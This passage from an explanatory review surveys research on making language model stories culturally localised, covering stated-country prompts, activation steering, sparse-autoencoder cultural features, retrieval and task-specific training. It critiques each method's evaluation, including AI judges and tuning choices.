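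GPT-4o also compared pairs of answers by Gemma 2 9B and picked the more stereotypical one, or declared a tie. It picked the answer to the prompt that stated the country in 13% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the answer to the prompt that didn't in about 1%. Again, part of the difference arises because stating the country succeeds in adding local content, and an answer without local content is unlikely to stereotype anyone.

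When a story involves a particular nationality, the words a model uses can be insulting as well as clichéd. Bhatt and colleagues compared the distinctive words in the children's stories in their study with a dataset of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the words were offensive on average. This method ignores context, so a word such as "poor" could be counted as offensive even in a sympathetic story.

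None of these results came from readers in the countries concerned. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) did use raters from the relevant cultures, but they rated single sentences instead of stories. GPT-4o wrote social rules based on the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States, such as that having an affair while married is immoral. Telling the model to answer as someone from the film's culture made no significant difference to how accurate or culturally specific the raters found the rules. Rules written by people were more specific with or without this instruction. The instruction may have added little because the plots already contained local names and customs.

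Other prompts add a step, such as inferring the user's background before answering or making notes on cultural items before translating. Both steps helped in some tests, but those tests did not measure variety or stereotyping in stories.

### How a steering vector works

Steering changes the model's activations and leaves the prompt alone. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of many questions, once with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and once without it. The steering vector for layer j is the difference between the two averages:

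v(j) = average of h(j) with the sentence − average of h(j) without it

As the model writes, the researchers add this vector to the activations of each new token, where α sets the strength:

h′(j) = h(j) + α × v(j)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Question about | With "I live in Turkey" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| a common name | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
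| a home city | (4, 6) | (2, 5) |
| Average | (4.5, 4) | (1.5, 3) |

The vector is (4.5, 4) − (1.5, 3) = (3, 1). If the next token's activations are (1, 3) and α is 2, steering changes them to (1, 3) + 2 × (3, 1) = (7, 5). Averaging over many questions cancels much of what is specific to individual names or cities and keeps what the sentence about Turkey adds to all the questions.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) instead builds each pair from one dilemma and two opposite responses, so that the vector points towards one end of a cultural value.

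### What steering changed

Veselovsky and colleagues tested vectors from English and from translated prompts on questions with one American and one local answer. These are the shares of local answers:

| Questions | No cue | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.61 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Customs, food and laws (written by an AI model) | 0.56 | 0.61 to 0.62 | 0.79 |
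| CulturalBench, an existing quiz | 0.75 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.86 |

The perfect score for cities is unsurprising, since once the user's country is known to be Turkey, the model only has to choose between Istanbul and Chicago. On the last two sets, steering achieved at most about 30% of the gain from stating the country. The researchers also picked the layer and steering strength that worked best for each country, apparently using the same questions they tested on, which would inflate the steered scores.

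A vector built only from questions about first names raised the score for cities from 0.43 to 0.67. This is the best evidence that the knowledge was already in the model, because a vector computed from names like Sergey and George can't have added information about which cities are in Russia.

To check that the vectors did more than push the model away from the American answer, the researchers repeated the test with five options, one for each country in the study. A model that ruled out the American option and guessed among the rest would be right 25% of the time. Steering produced the right answer 72% of the time for Bangladesh, 54% for Russia and 53% for Turkey, but only 31% for France. Stating the country produced the right answer at least 84% of the time for all of them. The French vector did little more than rule out the American answer, while the other three carried information about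 the culture or at least its region.

The five-option test couldn't reveal confusion between neighbours, because no two of its countries (Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States) border each other, but the sample texts do show some. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, the model gave the dabke with the Turkish vector, though it described the dance as Levantine. With the Bangladeshi vector, it gave Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. When they asked for a local recipe, the model gave a Syrian dip with the Turkish vector. Anyone from Turkey or Bangladesh would notice these mistakes, but a few samples don't show how often they happen.

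Steering reduced variety less than stating the country did. Across Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish, the average similarity between Gemma 2 9B's answers was 0.342 without a cue, 0.351 with steering and 0.380 with the country stated. The advantage in English is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for answers with the country stated, 0.339 and 0.297. The advantage may also come partly from steering being weaker, because if it leaves more answers without local content, those answers will be as varied as before. A fairer comparison would adjust the steering strength until both methods localised answers equally well.

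In every language but French, GPT-4o rated steered answers as less stereotypical than answers to prompts that named the country, and in every language but Turkish, it rated them as more faithful to the culture. The differences were clear only for stereotyping in English (16% against 40%) and faithfulness in Bengali (46% against 18%). In the other comparisons, the reported margins of error overlap. No one from the five countries checked the texts, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with such people. One steered American recipe for "true Texas chili" included kidney beans, which many Texans say do not belong in it.

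### Steering with features for 22 countries

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built steering vectors from parts that people can interpret. A vector built from averages doesn't show what it contains. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. For example, one that responds to olives and olive oil was especially active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

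The researchers gathered 4,334 statements about 22 countries. About half came from a collection of sentences from the web, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to avoid clichés and country names. For each statement, they recorded the highest activation of every feature. They kept the features whose activations revealed the most about which country a statement described, as measured by mutual information. They then averaged these features over each country's statements to get its cultural embedding.

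The paper illustrates this with four invented features, for rice, baseball, tea and breakfast. Breakfast is equally active for all three countries in the example, so it drops out. The others have these averages:

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.22 |

The researchers find the country a text most resembles by subtracting the mean from both the text's features and each country's, then calculating the cosine similarity. A text about a warm cup of tea, with features (0, 0, 8), scores 0.96 for the United Kingdom, −0.28 for Japan and −0.60 for the United States.

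The method steers towards a country by subtracting the average of the other countries' embeddings from that country's embedding, converting the result back into ordinary activations and adding it with strength α. For Japan, the difference is (4.67, −2.17, −0.83). Steering towards Japan would therefore suppress tea, even though the Japanese statements mention it, because the British ones mention it more. The method emphasises what distinguishes a country from the others, which may not be what people there do most often.

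#### Which countries the model defaults to

Khanuja and colleagues used the embeddings to measure cultural defaults in Gemma 2 9B's answers to the same kinds of creative prompts. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. An even split would give each of the 22 countries 4.5%. An index of concentration, which is zero for an even split, was 0.333. When the researchers named each country in turn, the index fell to 0.115, but 19.8% of answers were still closest to the United States. With steering, the index fell to about 0.05.

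Other studies find a default in the same direction, but the 60% total is less certain. The method assigns every text to a country, even a description of a sunset with pale lavender clouds and damp earth that could be set almost anywhere. Its list of countries includes none in sub-Saharan Africa or South America, and it has England and Scotland as well as the United Kingdom. The index is also a partly circular measure of steering, because the vectors strengthen the same features that the index depends on.

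#### Gains according to two AI judges

Two AI models compared steered texts with unsteered texts whose prompts stated the country. If the two models disagreed, the result was a tie. In the best setup, which used Gemma 2 9B, texts with steering alone won 48% of comparisons for cultural faithfulness and lost 24%. For rarity, meaning how little known the cultural content is, they won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with a stated country raised the win rates to 55% for faithfulness and 59% for rarity.

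The way the researchers set the steering strength α probably inflates these figures. For each country, they chose the lowest α at which the steered texts scored higher for cultural content than the texts with the country stated, provided that fluency stayed at 5 out of 10 or above. They don't mention using separate prompts to choose α. If they used the same ones, they partly selected for the result they reported.

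The judges may also give higher scores to clichés. When asked for a review of an imaginary gadget and told the user was from India, the unsteered model described a tea machine and greeted "fellow chai lovers". With steering added, it reviewed a "Divine Flute" from the house of Lord Krishna, and its faithfulness score rose from 7 to 8. An Egyptian story about a kite gained a point when steering added hieroglyphs, the god Horus and a narrator called Ka-Ra. Readers in Delhi or Cairo might well consider both clichéd. A high rarity score doesn't show that the content is true, because an invented custom also seems little known. Khanuja and colleagues didn't measure stereotyping or variety, so it is unknown whether steering made either worse.

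Results also varied by country. With steering alone, Thailand had 19 wins and 3 losses in 25 comparisons, while Egypt had 5 wins and 11 losses. When the prompt also named the country, Egypt's record improved to 13 wins and 5 losses. The researchers leave the reason open. The vector may have pointed to a region rather than to Egypt specifically, since Egypt and Turkey shared a leading feature concerning Islam and its cultural context. Russia's leading features concerned sanctions and international relations, which have little relevance to a bedtime story. More generally, research cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a steering vector can have no effect, a weaker effect or the opposite effect on some inputs.

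AI judges may also be reliable for one culture and not for another. Ochieng and colleagues compared the scores of five AI judges with those of people who had read the African stories about diabetes. The judges' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo readers (0.82 to 0.89) and Hausa readers (0.67 to 0.80), but not significantly with those of AmaXhosa readers. For the Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the readers' on a 100-point scale. Using two judges, as Khanuja and colleagues did, removes some random error but doesn't correct mistakes that both judges make.

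### Retrieval

Retrieval adds relevant text to the prompt before the model answers. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues tested it with a quiz and stories in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash either passages from a purpose-built cultural database or the results of a web search. Without retrieval, the model named Real Madrid as the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. With web search, it correctly chose Ethiopian Coffee, and its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2%.

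Nine people from each of ten countries rated how culturally informed the stories were. One prompt asked for a story set in Mexico in which people of various ages eat together and behave acceptably. Neither kind of retrieval made a significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.83). This might mean that missing facts were not the main problem, but search also sometimes made the model summarise a possible story instead of telling it, and the raters gave such answers low scores. In a separate test, the model had to guess someone's nationality from a single trait or answer that it was unsure. It chose the stereotypical nationality considerably more often with search.

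*LLMs as Cultural Archives* found that adding cultural knowledge to prompts improved models' English stories but barely changed their average accuracy on English multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o wrote chains of linked actions, such as the steps of preparing an Indonesian breakfast. Each of three smaller models then received one relevant chain before writing a story. Two annotators each from China, Indonesia and Egypt rated stories on 25 topics. Across the three models and countries, the chains raised cultural relevance by an average of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and also improved fluency and coherence. Isolated facts from another collection raised relevance by only 0.2 points. On two multiple-choice tests, neither the chains nor single links from them changed average accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points.

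A chain may suit a story better than a search result because it supplies an order of events as well as facts, and shows which details matter. But GPT-4o is larger than the three models that received its chains, so the gain could come from knowledge they lacked or from better use of knowledge they already had. The study also didn't measure variety, and wedding stories could easily become more alike if they all start from the same chain.

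In travel advice, as the lists of real restaurants showed, retrieval can improve accuracy without making the recommendations represent a place more fully.

### Training for the task

Developers can also train a model further on cultural data, often answers to the World Values Survey. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such general data doesn't teach a model everything it needs for a specific task. For example, learning how much people in Turkey value family doesn't teach a model that the "OK" hand sign is offensive there, which it would need to know to moderate Turkish posts.

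CultureManager starts with a few unlabelled examples of the task. GPT-4o writes search queries about the culture and the task, then turns the resulting web pages into about 1,000 labelled training examples per culture. CultureManager trains a separate small add-on for each culture so that conflicting norms don't interfere. When given a new text, the model classifies it by culture and uses the matching add-on.

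They tested Llama 3.1 8B on ten classification tasks, two in each of five languages, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic. These are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the languages:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 40.3 |
| Training on the culture's survey answers | 43.5 |
| Prompt with detailed cultural instructions | 48.7 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 |

Survey training helped little on average and lowered the Chinese score from 30.0 to 23.0, which supports the argument about a gap. But CultureManager's advantage over the prompt also came mostly from Chinese. Without Chinese, CultureManager averages 56.3 and the prompt 53.9. Two of the ten tasks were spam detection, where scores rose by 20 points in Chinese and 15 in Turkish. Spam has little to do with culture, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge, so the model may have learned more about the task than about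 the culture.

Every test asked for a label or a true-or-false answer, and nobody checked the training examples by hand. The study therefore can't show that task-aware training improves writing. Its argument still applies to writing, because learning survey answers gives a model no practice in deciding what a family in Pune would cook on an ordinary day.

Some evidence suggests that training a model for a particular country or language does not reliably improve its writing. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) had human evaluators rate continuations of passages from culturally significant literature. In Thai, the specialised model Typhoon scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 4.0, and some specialised models produced incoherent or repetitive text. Typhoon has only eight billion parameters, so its size may explain the result better than its training does.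 HyperClovaX, a larger Korean model, was competitive. Sarvam-M, which was trained further for Indian users, still needed an explicit cue.

Researchers could test training directly by using stories that people from a culture have corrected, since the corrections show which details matter as well as which are wrong. They could train one copy of a model on the corrected stories and another on the same facts in quiz form, then have other people from the culture judge new stories from each model.
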